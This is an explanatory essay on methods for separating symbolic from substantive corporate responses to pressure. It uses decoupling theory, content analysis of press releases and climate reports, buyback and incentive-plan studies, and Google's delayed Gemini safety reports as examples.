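# Methods for separating symbolic from substantive corporate responses to pressure

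## What makes a corporate response symbolic or substantive

A symbolic response to pressure from activists, investors, legislators or the press changes what a company says or formally adopts without a matching change in what it does. A substantive response changes the company's operations in the direction demanded. Sociologists and management scholars have studied the difference since the 1970s, using early examples such as schools and hospitals and later ones such as executive pay, pollution and climate pledges. The same distinction now applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

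A dispute from 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties in telling symbolic responses from substantive ones. On 25 March, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Ten months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the company had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). TIME reported that the card came 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests, and that a 17-page account of specific evaluations followed on 28 April. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of breaking its word. They wanted it to define deployment as the moment when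 the public can use a model, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name all outside testers with the dates of their tests (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). A company spokesperson replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

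The demands made of a company are a better test of whether anything changed than the company's statement, which describes what it said it was already doing. An outsider can check each demand against a date or a list of names. Google had a safety report ready when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* pointed readers to it the same day. Early in 2026, Google released an upgrade to the model's Deep Think mode, at first without safety results. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said that the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has sections on independent external testing, a subject missing from the first report on Gemini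 2.5 Pro. But Google had announced on 30 September that it was releasing Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, so the argument over what counts as deployment continues in a new form.

That record is mixed, and even a perfect one would not show whether the letter had any effect. The company had already said in May 2025, three months before the letter, that a longer technical report was coming.

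Activist pressure is an attempt by people outside a company's management to change its conduct by making its present conduct more damaging to the company. Campaigners protest, boycott, file shareholder resolutions and lobby for new law. PauseAI used ordinary methods of this kind. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025) laid out a dated list of alleged violations and called a protest for 30 June, at which the group expected more than 100 people. Its members also wrote to their MPs. These tactics work through reputation and the threat of regulation rather than directly through revenue, and a company can sometimes solve a reputational problem with a reply that improves its reputation without changing its conduct.

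### Formal structure and daily work

The theory behind the distinction comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They separated an organisation's formal structure (its offices, departments and programmes, and the policies that link them) from its daily work. They thought that many organisations build formal structure because the law, the professions and public opinion expect it, rather than to coordinate work, as earlier theorists had assumed. For example, firms acquire environmental departments once pollution becomes a public issue and a profession grows up around it. Having such a department gives a firm legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the department reduces pollution.

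The structure society expects of an organisation can get in the way of its work. General rules may not suit particular jobs, and different groups' expectations contradict each other. An organisation that enforced every rule on itself would mostly produce a public record of its own inconsistency. Organisations therefore let practice diverge from policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They described several ways organisations maintain this gap. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not supervise it closely. Organisations make their goals vague, so that a hospital is accountable for treating patients but not for curing them. Inspections become ceremonial, and performance data are no longer visible.

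Decoupling is hard to measure because the wider the gap between an organisation's policies and its practices, the stronger its reason not to keep records that would reveal it. Researchers cannot count on outsiders to have collected this data, since Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also tend to accept credentials at face value.

In 1992, Mahon and Waddock distinguished between symbolic and substantive action by companies. As quoted in Hudson's *Symbolic responses*, they described symbolic action as an attempt to "frame" an issue, and substantive action as moves to deal with the situation "in specific, identifiable ways", which often require money, equipment or staff. A later model of how industries react to public problems used this distinction and assumed that firms begin with symbolic action and gradually shift to substantive action, though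 the definitions don't guarantee that order.

### Intent, effort and results

Researchers disagree about what counts as proof that a response is symbolic or substantive. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of environmental management articles in the journal *Business Strategy and the Environment*, found that researchers use the two terms differently and sorted the meanings into three frames: intent, effort and results.

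Researchers who classify responses by intent call an action substantive if the company took it to deal with the problem, and symbolic if the aim was to be seen dealing with it. Their evidence is internal documents, interviews and the order in which people took decisions. Public explanations are weak evidence of intent. *Corporate Purpose*, an essay on how companies account for their existence, treats stated motives as justifications that an audience will accept, not as a view of anyone's actual reasons. Interviews get closer to those reasons but take a lot of work. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination from the centre,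 the response was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emergent, and in the emergent cases there may be no intent to discover.

Effort means the depth of operational change. To assess it, a researcher looks for budgets, staff and altered production processes, which, unlike motives, leave evidence. *Demand-driven Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) applied this idea to environmental disasters that were each caused by a single firm but drew attention to its whole industry. Firms in the affected industries raised their overall scores for corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning a company's conduct towards society and the environment, but most of the rise came from diversity and human rights. Environmental performance improved modestly, through added strengths, while the environmental concerns held against the firms did not decrease. A researcher who looked only at the total score would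 have missed this and concluded that the industry was responding to the disaster. A summary of the paper suggests that so few firms went further because substantive action reduced short-term margins, though it improved credit ratings in the long run, while symbolic action kept investors' support at a lower cost.

Results are improvements in the thing the critics complained about, such as lower emissions. Researchers who judge climate promises by results have reached opposite verdicts, even though results seem to be the strongest evidence. *Corporate net zero targets* compares firms that adopted long-term net zero targets with firms that did not, before and after adoption, and reports little sign of large or immediate effects. *Corporate Green Pledges* dates the decarbonisation commitments of US public firms from news articles and finds that pledges predict sizable falls in emissions, with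 effects that tend to be strongest in the dirtiest industries. The two papers study different promises, since a firm with a target for a distant year need do little now, whereas decarbonisation pledges in general include nearer and more definite ones. Even people who agree to judge by results therefore can't give one answer for all climate pledges.

The same company can be judged differently depending on whether the test is intent, effort or results. Suppose a steelmaker's directors want to cut emissions and spend heavily on a new kind of furnace, but it does not work. The response was substantive in intent and effort but not in results. A competitor closes an old furnace because demand has collapsed, and its emissions fall by a third. Judged by results alone, the competitor has the better climate record, even though it did not consider the climate when it closed the furnace.

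The definitions of symbolic and substantive response are based mostly on effort, meaning what a company does, but effort alone does not make a response substantive. The change also has to go in the direction demanded, which is where the firms in the disaster study fell short, and it has to be one the company would not have made without the pressure. None of the three frames establishes what the company would have done otherwise. Google's same-day report for Gemini 3 was a change of practice in the direction the parliamentarians wanted, but it gives no direct evidence of motive, and publication dates cannot show whether the model was any safer.

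### Policies that fail although people follow them

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, their name for the gap Meyer and Rowan had described, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not produce the intended result. For example, a factory may deliver every hour of safety training that its rules require and have as many accidents as before. Bromley and Powell argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align practice with policy, and that means-ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential.

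Bromley and Powell expected this second gap to divert resources from the core goal. When nobody can see how the means relate to the ends, organisations add more monitoring and evaluation, their internal structures grow more complicated, and reform never finishes. This makes it harder to treat spending as a sign of substance, because the money and staff are real even when they are diverted from that goal.

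Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to using "decoupling" for both policies that nobody implements and policies that do not work, because the two have little in common. A company that ignores its policy risks its legitimacy if outsiders start to monitor it, whereas an ineffective policy is a technical problem of costs and organisational design. They also doubted that goals are stable enough for means to be decoupled from them, since people often choose their goals after seeing what means they have. The dispute over the label matters mainly to theorists, but changeable goals also create a practical problem. A company that picks a target it was already on course to reach will show no gap between policy and practice or between means and ends.

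Haack and Schoeneborn were responding to an article by Frank Wijen, who had argued that closing one gap can widen the other, because strictly enforcing a sustainability standard secures compliance but may make the standard's goal harder to achieve. If he is right, a perfect compliance record is weak evidence of success where problems are complex, and researchers need separate evidence for each kind of decoupling. They can identify a policy that nobody follows from a record of conduct, but to identify a policy that does not work, they also need a record of outcomes and some account of what else could have affected those outcomes.

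### Five hard cases

Whether a response counts as symbolic or substantive depends on the criteria used, though this is less obvious when a company simply keeps its promise or does nothing to fulfil it. The table shows how five less clear cases rate on intent, effort and results, and then how they fit the definitions of symbolic and substantive response.

| Case | Intent | Effort | Results | As a reply to pressure |
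|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy announced and ignored | Usually symbolic, though neglect can be unplanned | Symbolic | Symbolic | Symbolic, with policy-practice decoupling |
| A policy carried out in full with no effect | Substantive if the company expected it to work | Substantive | Symbolic | Substantive, with means-ends decoupling |
| A change already planned, relabelled as a concession | Symbolic | Substantive | Substantive if performance improves | Symbolic, since only the label answers the pressure |
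| A token committee that later binds the company | Symbolic at the start | Symbolic, then substantive | Depends on what its decisions achieve | Symbolic until it first alters a decision |
| A real change never announced | Unknown from public sources | Substantive | Substantive if performance improves | Substantive if pressure caused it |

A policy that a company announces but never implements is the classic case of a symbolic response. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations announced share repurchase programmes under pressure to show control over their managers. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac tracked which of them carried out the plans. All three frames tend to classify unimplemented policies the same way. The only real doubt is about intent, because a company may announce a policy in good faith and then lose the budget or the executive behind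 it.

A policy that people follow to no effect is substantive under the definitions. Calling it symbolic would group a company that tried and failed with one that never tried. But if it is called substantive, critics might mistake activity for success, so a second label, means-ends decoupling, is used to prevent that.

Researchers who measure only effort or results can mistake a relabelled plan for a substantive response, because the operational change is real. Google's longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to being such a case. Google had announced the report in May, and Nolan dates it to late June 2025, which was also when PauseAI had called its protest. A campaigner could easily have claimed the report as a win. Google did not present it as a concession, but if it had, it would have been relabelling an existing plan. A researcher can detect such relabelling only with evidence of the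 plan from before the pressure began.

A judgment that a response is symbolic or substantive needs to specify a date, because the response can change. A board might create a committee to quiet its critics, give it no powers, and find two years later that it cannot overrule the committee's advice without a scandal. Haack and Schoeneborn argue that managers who commit themselves publicly to a value become "morally entrapped", because others can take them to task for breaking the promise. On this view, decoupling may be a passing phase. Token structures can also make a firm more receptive to later demands. The committee is still symbolic on the day the board creates it, though, and many such committees never become substantive.

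Studies of corporate claims are most likely to miss changes that companies make without announcing them. Some businesses now say little about their climate work because they fear being accused of greenwashing. Brandtner (2021) compared survey answers from nonprofit organisations with five million words of text from their websites, and found that ratings led some organisations to play down management practices they had. A researcher who only starts from public statements and looks for matching conduct will miss such organisations, so the researcher also needs to start from conduct and look for matching statements.

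Many responses mix these cases. In *That's none of my business*, Frisch et al. tracked 20 heavy emitters from Asia, Europe and the Americas over a long period and concluded that the distinction between symbolic and substantive is not enough to understand corporate climate action. This is a reason to apply the terms to particular responses, such as one policy or committee, and to be cautious about applying them to a whole company.

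### Symbolic does not mean insincere

In research, a response can be both symbolic and honest, though in ordinary speech "symbolic" often implies a trick. Google's statement to the press in August 2025 may have been entirely accurate. TIME reports that the company did share Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release. The statement was still symbolic because it didn't commit Google to anything beyond what it was already doing.

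Sincerity and symbolism can support each other. Meyer and Rowan held that the confidence people display in a formal structure is "in no way fraudulent", because those who commit themselves to the façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. Crilly and colleagues likewise found unplanned gaps between policy and practice, where nobody in particular had set out to deceive. Those who apply the pressure may also want a symbol. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question the usual assumption among theorists of decoupling that policymakers mean what they say when they promote a practice. If a demand is symbolic, a company that responds with a symbolic policy may have fully met it.

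Researchers can be too quick to see deceit, but according to the management scholar James Westphal they also overlook symbolism. *Systemic Symbolic Management, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Corporate Purpose: A Cautionary Tale* (Westphal, 2023) describes decoupling as a feature of the whole system of corporate governance. In a talk on the paper, *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, Westphal says that when researchers see that a company has written social or environmental criteria into its executives' pay, they mistakenly take this as a sign that there is no decoupling. The company has formally adopted the criteria, but may have done so only as a token.

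His main examples are American. He says that, except in rare cases, social performance has only a token place in executive pay plans. Many boards now have a sustainability committee, but in his surveys and interviews directors did not normally expect the full board to consider the committee's subjects when deciding on strategy. If the other directors discussed social or environmental issues, they tended to do so after the decision, while preparing to explain it to outsiders. Managers still cited the committees as proof of commitment.

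The figures on pay partly support him. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) divides the measures that determine executives' short-term bonuses into conventional ones, such as financial results, and environmental, social and governance (ESG) ones. Binding conventional measures account for 87 percent of the variation in incentive pay and binding ESG measures for 1 percent, which suggests that executives have very little money at risk over ESG goals. However, a target that executives meet every year adds nothing to the variation in their pay, whether they meet it because it is easy or because they work hard for it.

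Westphal's evidence on committees avoids this weakness because it concerns the order of events. If the board consults a committee only after deciding, the committee cannot have influenced the decision, however sincere its members or large its budget. A committee's existence is therefore a poor indicator of a substantive response. The dates in the board's minutes would be a better one, but outsiders rarely see them.

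## Measuring what a company claims

Many studies of corporate responses begin with what companies publish, because outsiders can read nearly all of it but rarely see a board's minutes. Researchers turn this text into data through content analysis, which means sorting passages into categories under written rules and counting them. Each passage counted is one claim. It may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole press release, and the choice affects the totals. A release that announces five donations is one claim if researchers count releases, but perhaps five if they count sentences.

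### From text to counts

The first step is to choose the texts. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), a study of boycotts, used press releases because companies can issue them at short notice and they reach the same news outlets that cover a protest. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, who study climate promises, preferred annual reports, which are legally binding and so give companies more reason to be accurate. But annual reports appear too rarely to show much about how a company reacted within six months of a protest.

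The next step is to write a codebook, which defines each category and settles borderline cases with examples. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 works on automated text analysis, compares two sentences, one about a company that made 10 million computers in a year and the other about a company that made 10 million solar panels. A widely used language model labels only the second as being about climate. But if solar panels are what the company sells, the second sentence may be no more of a climate statement than the first. The codebook needs a rule for such cases, or coders will label them differently.

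Two or more people then independently code the same sample of texts. They compare results, rewrite any rules that caused disagreement and code the remaining texts. Finally, the researcher counts the claims in each period, usually before and after some event, and compares them with the company's total output, because a company that doubles its press releases will probably issue more claims of every kind.

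### Checking that coders agree

Two coders will agree on some passages by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of passages on which the coders agree. E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

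Suppose two coders read the same 100 press releases and look for prosocial claims, which are public statements that present the company as serving social norms or the common good. Both mark 20 releases as prosocial and both reject 65. The first coder alone marks another 10, and the second alone marks another 5. They agree on 85 releases, so the observed agreement, A, is 0.85. The first coder marked 30 releases and the second 25, so by chance they would both mark 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the releases and both reject 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The agreement expected by chance, E, is therefore 0.60. Kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E) = 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. On one common scale, that counts as "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are conventions.

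Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when claims are rare. If only 4 releases in 100 are prosocial, a coder who marks none of them will agree with a careful colleague 96 percent of the time, but kappa will be 0. A high kappa shows only that the coders applied the codebook in the same way, so if the codebook is bad, they will agree on the wrong answers.

### How companies answer a boycott

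McDonnell and King used this method to find out whether companies defend themselves against boycotts by publicising their good works. Their assistants searched six national US newspapers for boycotts announced from 1990 to 2005 against publicly traded companies, and found 195 boycotts with 237 targets. McDonnell and King excluded 16 targets that lacked full financial data or changed hands that year, which left 221 cases, each pairing one boycott with one company.

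For each case, they searched two press release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, for releases about social action from six months before the boycott's announcement to six months after. Social action included disaster relief, support for the arts, diversity programmes and environmental protection. They excluded news of awards because the company could not control when it came out. The search produced 1,283 claims.

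The average boycotted company issued 2.42 prosocial releases before the boycott and 3.37 after it, an increase of about 39 percent. The number of its other releases, which averaged about 54 before the boycott, did not change significantly. Among 221 comparison companies that were similar in size, reputation and earlier claims but were not the boycott's targets, the average number of prosocial releases fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. The main regression implies that a boycott raised the rate of prosocial claims by roughly 58 percent relative to the comparison companies.

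Companies varied widely around these averages, from one that issued 12 fewer claims after its boycott to one that issued 17 more. Only about 5 percent of all releases were prosocial. A check on the coders is most useful when a category is this rare, but McDonnell and King give no figure for agreement between coders. This omission weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because their rule was fairly simple and coding errors could produce the rise only if they differed before and after the boycott.

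Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of prosocial claims by the targeted company. Some boycotts drew more coverage than others. The Rainbow/PUSH Coalition's 2001 boycott of Toyota over a racially offensive commercial, for example, drew more than the American String Teachers Association's 1996 boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cellists look nerdy. But the average boycott received fewer than two articles after the initial announcement, so press coverage can explain only a modest part of most companies' reactions.

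Companies in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies made claims at a 30 percent higher rate than those in the middle third. Companies that had issued prosocial releases before a boycott also issued more afterwards, especially if the boycott was prominent. Among companies with three earlier claims, those that faced heavy coverage were more than twice as likely to increase their claims as those that faced light coverage.

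The one exception was highly ranked companies that had already made many claims. They reacted less than other companies with as many claims, which McDonnell and King attribute to executives feeling that their past publicity would protect them. This finding is less secure than the overall rise, which also appears in an earlier draft of the paper. In that draft, which used fewer boycotts and a different outcome measure, McDonnell and King found instead that a good reputation went with a larger increase among companies that had publicised a lot of social action.

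None of the releases mentioned the boycott. The authors take this as a sign that companies try to dilute bad publicity without giving the activists any recognition. The search method may also partly explain it, since a release that argued with the boycotters might not have counted as social action. The companies issued more releases, but the releases did not change in length, in how often they announced a donation or named a partner organisation, or in the size of the donations.

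The study measures only what companies announced. The authors did not check whether a company that announced a donation paid it, or whether it had been giving the same amount for years without publicizing it. Nor did they test whether companies that made more claims were less likely to change the practice that had provoked the boycott. The earlier draft blurred the difference between claims and conduct by calling the press releases "social actions" and describing a rise in "corporate social activity", whereas the published article calls them prosocial claims and treats them as communication. The extra releases look like symbolic responses, and many probably were, but a company could issue three releases about literacy and also concede to the boycotters. To find out which responses were only symbolic, a researcher would have to compare the claims with a record of what the companies did.

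### Grading claims for substance

Counting claims gives a slogan the same weight as a detailed promise, so many researchers also grade each claim. They ask whether it is specific or vague and whether it describes a past action or a future intention. They can also record whether it includes a number, a date and a person responsible. The table applies these questions to four invented statements.

| Statement | Time | Detail | Number | Date | Person responsible |
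|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about the climate." | None | Vague | No | No | No |
| "We will reduce our emissions." | Future | Vague | No | No | No |
| "Last year we replaced the boilers at our Leeds plant." | Past | Specific | No | Yes | No |
| "We will cut factory emissions 40 percent below their 2020 level by 2030, and our chief operating officer is responsible." | Future | Specific | Yes | Yes | Yes |

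Each detail makes the claim easier to check. The number sets how much the company has to do, the date sets the deadline, and the name identifies whom critics can question. An outsider can check the boilers now but must wait to check the emissions target. Google's statement in August 2025 that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks" would score low on this scale because it gave no dates or numbers, though it named one outside tester.

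A percentage target can mislead if its base year isn't given, since a 40 percent cut from a year of unusually high emissions may require little effort. The base year is also harder to extract with software than the rest of a target. According to Calamai and colleagues, a system that Schimanski and others built to read climate targets correctly identified the year of a net zero target 95 percent of the time and the percentage of a planned reduction 88 percent of the time, but the base year only 68 percent.

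### The cheap talk index

Hand-coding takes too long for thousands of reports, so researchers train language models to do it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody, and Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, built an index of it for corporate climate reporting. They began with a general language model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. The result, ClimateBERT, then learned from hand-coded paragraphs to recognise climate commitments and to separate specific ones from vague ones. The index is a simple ratio:

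cheap talk index = vague climate commitments / all climate commitments

A report with ten commitments, four of them vague, scores 0.4. If the company adds five more vague ones the next year and changes nothing else, the score rises to 0.6. If it deletes all its commitments, it has no score, so the index cannot detect companies that act without announcing commitments.

The team applied the index to 14,584 annual reports covering 2010 to 2020 from roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large listed companies. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments rose by nearly 20 percent over the period, while the ratio of vague to specific commitments rose by almost 80 percent. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150 percent and cheap talk by more than 60 percent.

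The index was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher among companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary reporting framework. It was about 4 to 6 points lower among companies that the investor group Climate Action 100+ had targeted for engagement. The contrast is plausible because a company can easily join a list of supporters, while large shareholders who ask questions may want figures. But these are associations, and investors do not choose their targets at random.

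The team also found that companies with more negative environmental news coverage had higher scores. This fits what McDonnell and King found about boycotts, except that boycotted companies issued more claims, of the same quality as before, while companies with bad environmental press made a larger share of vague claims.

The evidence only weakly supports Bingler and colleagues' conclusion that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more. They found no significant relationship between the index and changes in emissions over the full period from 2010 to 2020. A relationship appears from 2017 to 2020, mainly for total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. A single company's score on the index is a poor guide to how its emissions will change.

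The classifiers behind the index make many mistakes. Researchers usually score classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. Calamai and colleagues report that ClimateBERT scored 81 percent for spotting commitments and 77 percent for specificity. A much simpler method that looks only at word frequencies scored 75 percent on both, so the language model was only slightly better at the distinction on which the index depends.

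The people who coded the training texts also had trouble judging specificity. Their agreement was 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two coders and on which 0 again means chance-level agreement. This is a more serious problem than the F1 score. If people hardly agree on which commitments are vague, a model that scores 77 percent has learned to reproduce one set of contestable judgments. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of reports, so the upward trend may well be real, but systematic errors remain. For example, a model that treats any paragraph containing a figure as specific would favour companies that use many figures.

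### Newer models, older labels

Language models have improved greatly since then, but several recent projects still rely on the same hand-coded texts. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applied four ClimateBERT classifiers, including the ones for commitment and specificity, to the reports of 828 US-listed companies and linked the results to emissions. These classifiers process one paragraph at a time, so if a company states a goal in one paragraph and its deadline in the next, they can label the first as vague.

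Researchers describe the labels inconsistently. According to Calamai and colleagues, a paragraph counts as a "commitment" if it contains either a future target or an action already taken. *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for climate language models, likewise combines planned and ongoing actions. But *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), which tests a newer model on the same task, describes the task as separating pledges from measures already implemented. Anyone who relied on that description could mistake a combined count of promises and actions for a count of only one of them.

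*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2025) re-examined 29 sets of hand-coded climate texts and found problems with the coding in 96 percent of them. It also checked a sample of the answers marked wrong for a model working without training examples. The human label was clearly wrong in 16.6 percent of these cases, and another 38.8 percent were ambiguous. A stronger model can avoid the problem of judging paragraphs in isolation by reading a whole report at once, but researchers cannot measure its accuracy properly if the labels they grade it against are wrong.

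Classifiers also tend to perform worse on real texts than in tests, because developers often test them on samples in which half the passages are claims. Calamai and colleagues calculate that a classifier with an F1 of 90 percent on such a sample would score 47 percent on texts where only 5 percent of passages are claims. In a set of 1,000 paragraphs with 50 claims, a classifier that labels 90 percent of both claims and other paragraphs correctly would find 45 of the claims and wrongly flag 95 others, so about two-thirds of the paragraphs it flagged would not be claims. A researcher who uses a language model should therefore hand-code a random sample of the texts being studied and report how closely the model's labels match the human ones.

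### A precise promise and a vague one

Suppose one company publishes the last statement in the table, with its 40 percent target, deadline and responsible executive, and then does nothing. A second company writes only that it is "working to reduce our impact on the environment", but it replaces its furnaces and its emissions fall by a quarter.

Content analysis ranks these companies in the wrong order. If each report contains no other commitments, the first company has a cheap talk score of 0, the best possible, and the second has a score of 1, the worst. Better coders or a better model would not help, because the first statement is specific and both have been coded correctly. A company that knows how investors grade reports can also earn a good score by adding a number and a date. Bingler and colleagues cite research finding that companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms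 to read it.

Specificity is still worth measuring, because it makes a company easier to hold to account. In 2030, anyone with the first company's emissions figures will be able to show that it broke its promise, and a journalist could ask the chief operating officer about progress well before then. Nobody could show that the second company had broken its promise, even if it had done nothing. But none of the text-based greenwashing indicators that Calamai and colleagues reviewed has been tested against a substantial set of verified cases, so researchers do not know how often precise promises turn out to be empty.

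## Checking whether policies and pledges were carried out

A company adopts a policy when its board or managers formally approve it, and implements the policy when it does what the policy calls for. Adoption usually appears in an announcement or a board document, and implementation in payments, purchases or changed operations.

To test whether a company carried out a policy, a researcher identifies the transaction that would fulfil it and then looks for that transaction. Share repurchase programmes, or buybacks, are a convenient example because they call for only one kind of transaction. A board authorises the company to buy a certain number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, but does not have to say when. Suppose a board authorises ten million shares in March 1988. The researcher records the date and the number, then searches for purchases in each following year. If the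 company buys 900,000 shares in the first year and none after that, it has carried out 9 percent of the programme.

Even in this simple case, the researcher has to decide how many years to wait before calling the programme unfinished and make sure that the 900,000 shares do not belong to an older programme that was still open.

### Incentive plans that paid nobody

In the 1980s, large investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on performance. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which award shares or cash if the company meets profit goals over three to six years. An executive can earn nothing from such a plan until the board makes a grant under it, so researchers can check whether a plan was carried out by looking for grants.

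Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, looked for grants at 408 large and medium-sized US companies, using data from 1982 to 1992. Their main source was the proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. They identified new plans, leaving out updates to old ones, and then checked separately whether the company had announced any grants. Of the 197 plans that companies adopted from 1985 to 1991, 102, or 52 percent, had no announced grants. In case some boards had just been slow, they also searched later years, but found that every company that made grants had announced them at the same time as the plan.

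This yes-or-no test can overstate how fully companies implemented their plans. Grants ranged from 2 to 93 percent of total compensation and averaged 26 percent. A company at the bottom of that range counted as having implemented its plan, although its chief executive had little money at stake.

Investors rewarded companies whose plans produced no grants as much as companies that made grants, even though shareholders could have checked for grants in the proxy statement. Westphal and Zajac measured excess returns, meaning the change in a company's share price beyond what the market's movement would predict. Over the two days around the mailing of the proxy statement, the average excess return was 2.13 percent for companies that made no grants and 1.85 percent for companies that did. The gains lasted more than a year. About half of the proxy statements explained that the plan would align the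 chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. Among companies that made no grants, those that gave this explanation gained 2.83 percent and the others 1.37 percent.

The unused plans may also have protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors were asking companies to stop letting one person be both chief executive and board chair. Westphal and Zajac's regression implies that a company that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years had about 56 percent lower odds of separating the two jobs than a company with no new plan. A dominant chief executive might cause both outcomes, by preventing the plan from being used and refusing to give up the position of chair. The regression adjusted for several measures of the board's power, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

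### Buybacks left unfinished

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) measured how much of each buyback programme a company carried out instead of sorting programmes into two groups. They followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after adoption, they divided the number of shares the company bought by the number it could have bought under the programme that year.

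The average was 9 percent a year. This is not a completion rate, since a company that bought 9 percent of the original number every year would have completed 45 percent of its programme after five years. The study also found that these companies had left an average of 57 percent of the shares unbought under the programmes they had adopted in the previous ten years, which gives a better idea of the total. The article does not report how many programmes led to no purchases at all, so it has no equivalent of the 52 percent figure for incentive plans.

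Westphal and Zajac found that companies completed less of their buybacks if the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured this power with an index of four facts, including whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Companies also completed less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies with unfinished buybacks, or if the companies themselves had left incentive plans unused. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn, from experience and each other, that announcing a policy can be enough without carrying it out.

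These relationships are statistically significant but small. A typical difference in the chief executive's power was associated with a difference of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, which averaged 9 percent. Companies with board ties only to companies that had bought none of their authorised shares differed by about 2 points from those with ties only to companies that had bought all of them. The results support the theory about which companies decouple, but the relationships are too weak to identify the companies that would not buy.

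A company may leave a buyback unfinished for an innocent reason, such as a lawsuit or price war that uses up the cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are random and so cannot explain why powerful chief executives complete less of their buybacks. This defends the overall pattern well, but it does not help a researcher classify a single programme. The company is unlikely to help either. Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases and False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a larger buyback than it expects to complete, which gives executives a strong reason not to write such an intention down.

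According to *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry found that some companies announce buyback programmes they never plan to pursue, but that such "phantom" programmes are rare. This is compatible with the 57 percent figure, because Westphal and Zajac counted every share that a company did not buy, whatever the reason, while Ikenberry was concerned with programmes that companies never meant to carry out.

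US companies did not have to report whether they were buying shares under their repurchase programmes until January 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require the figures in quarterly and annual filings. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracks the 365 programmes announced in 2004 and concludes that companies had become more likely to complete them. Other changes in 2004 may have contributed, but the result suggests that a disclosure rule can increase implementation as well as make it easier to measure.

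### Four oil companies' words and spending

A pledge to move from oil to clean energy is harder to track than a buyback pledge because no single transaction would fulfil it. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies wrote, planned and spent from 2009 to 2020.

They first counted how often 39 keywords appeared in the companies' annual reports and divided the count by the length of each report. They then scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 on pledges and disclosure and 11 on actions. On each indicator, a company received +1 for a statement or step towards clean energy, −1 for one in the opposite direction and 0 if the researchers found no evidence. Finally, they collected figures on production, earnings and capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as oil platforms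 and wind farms.

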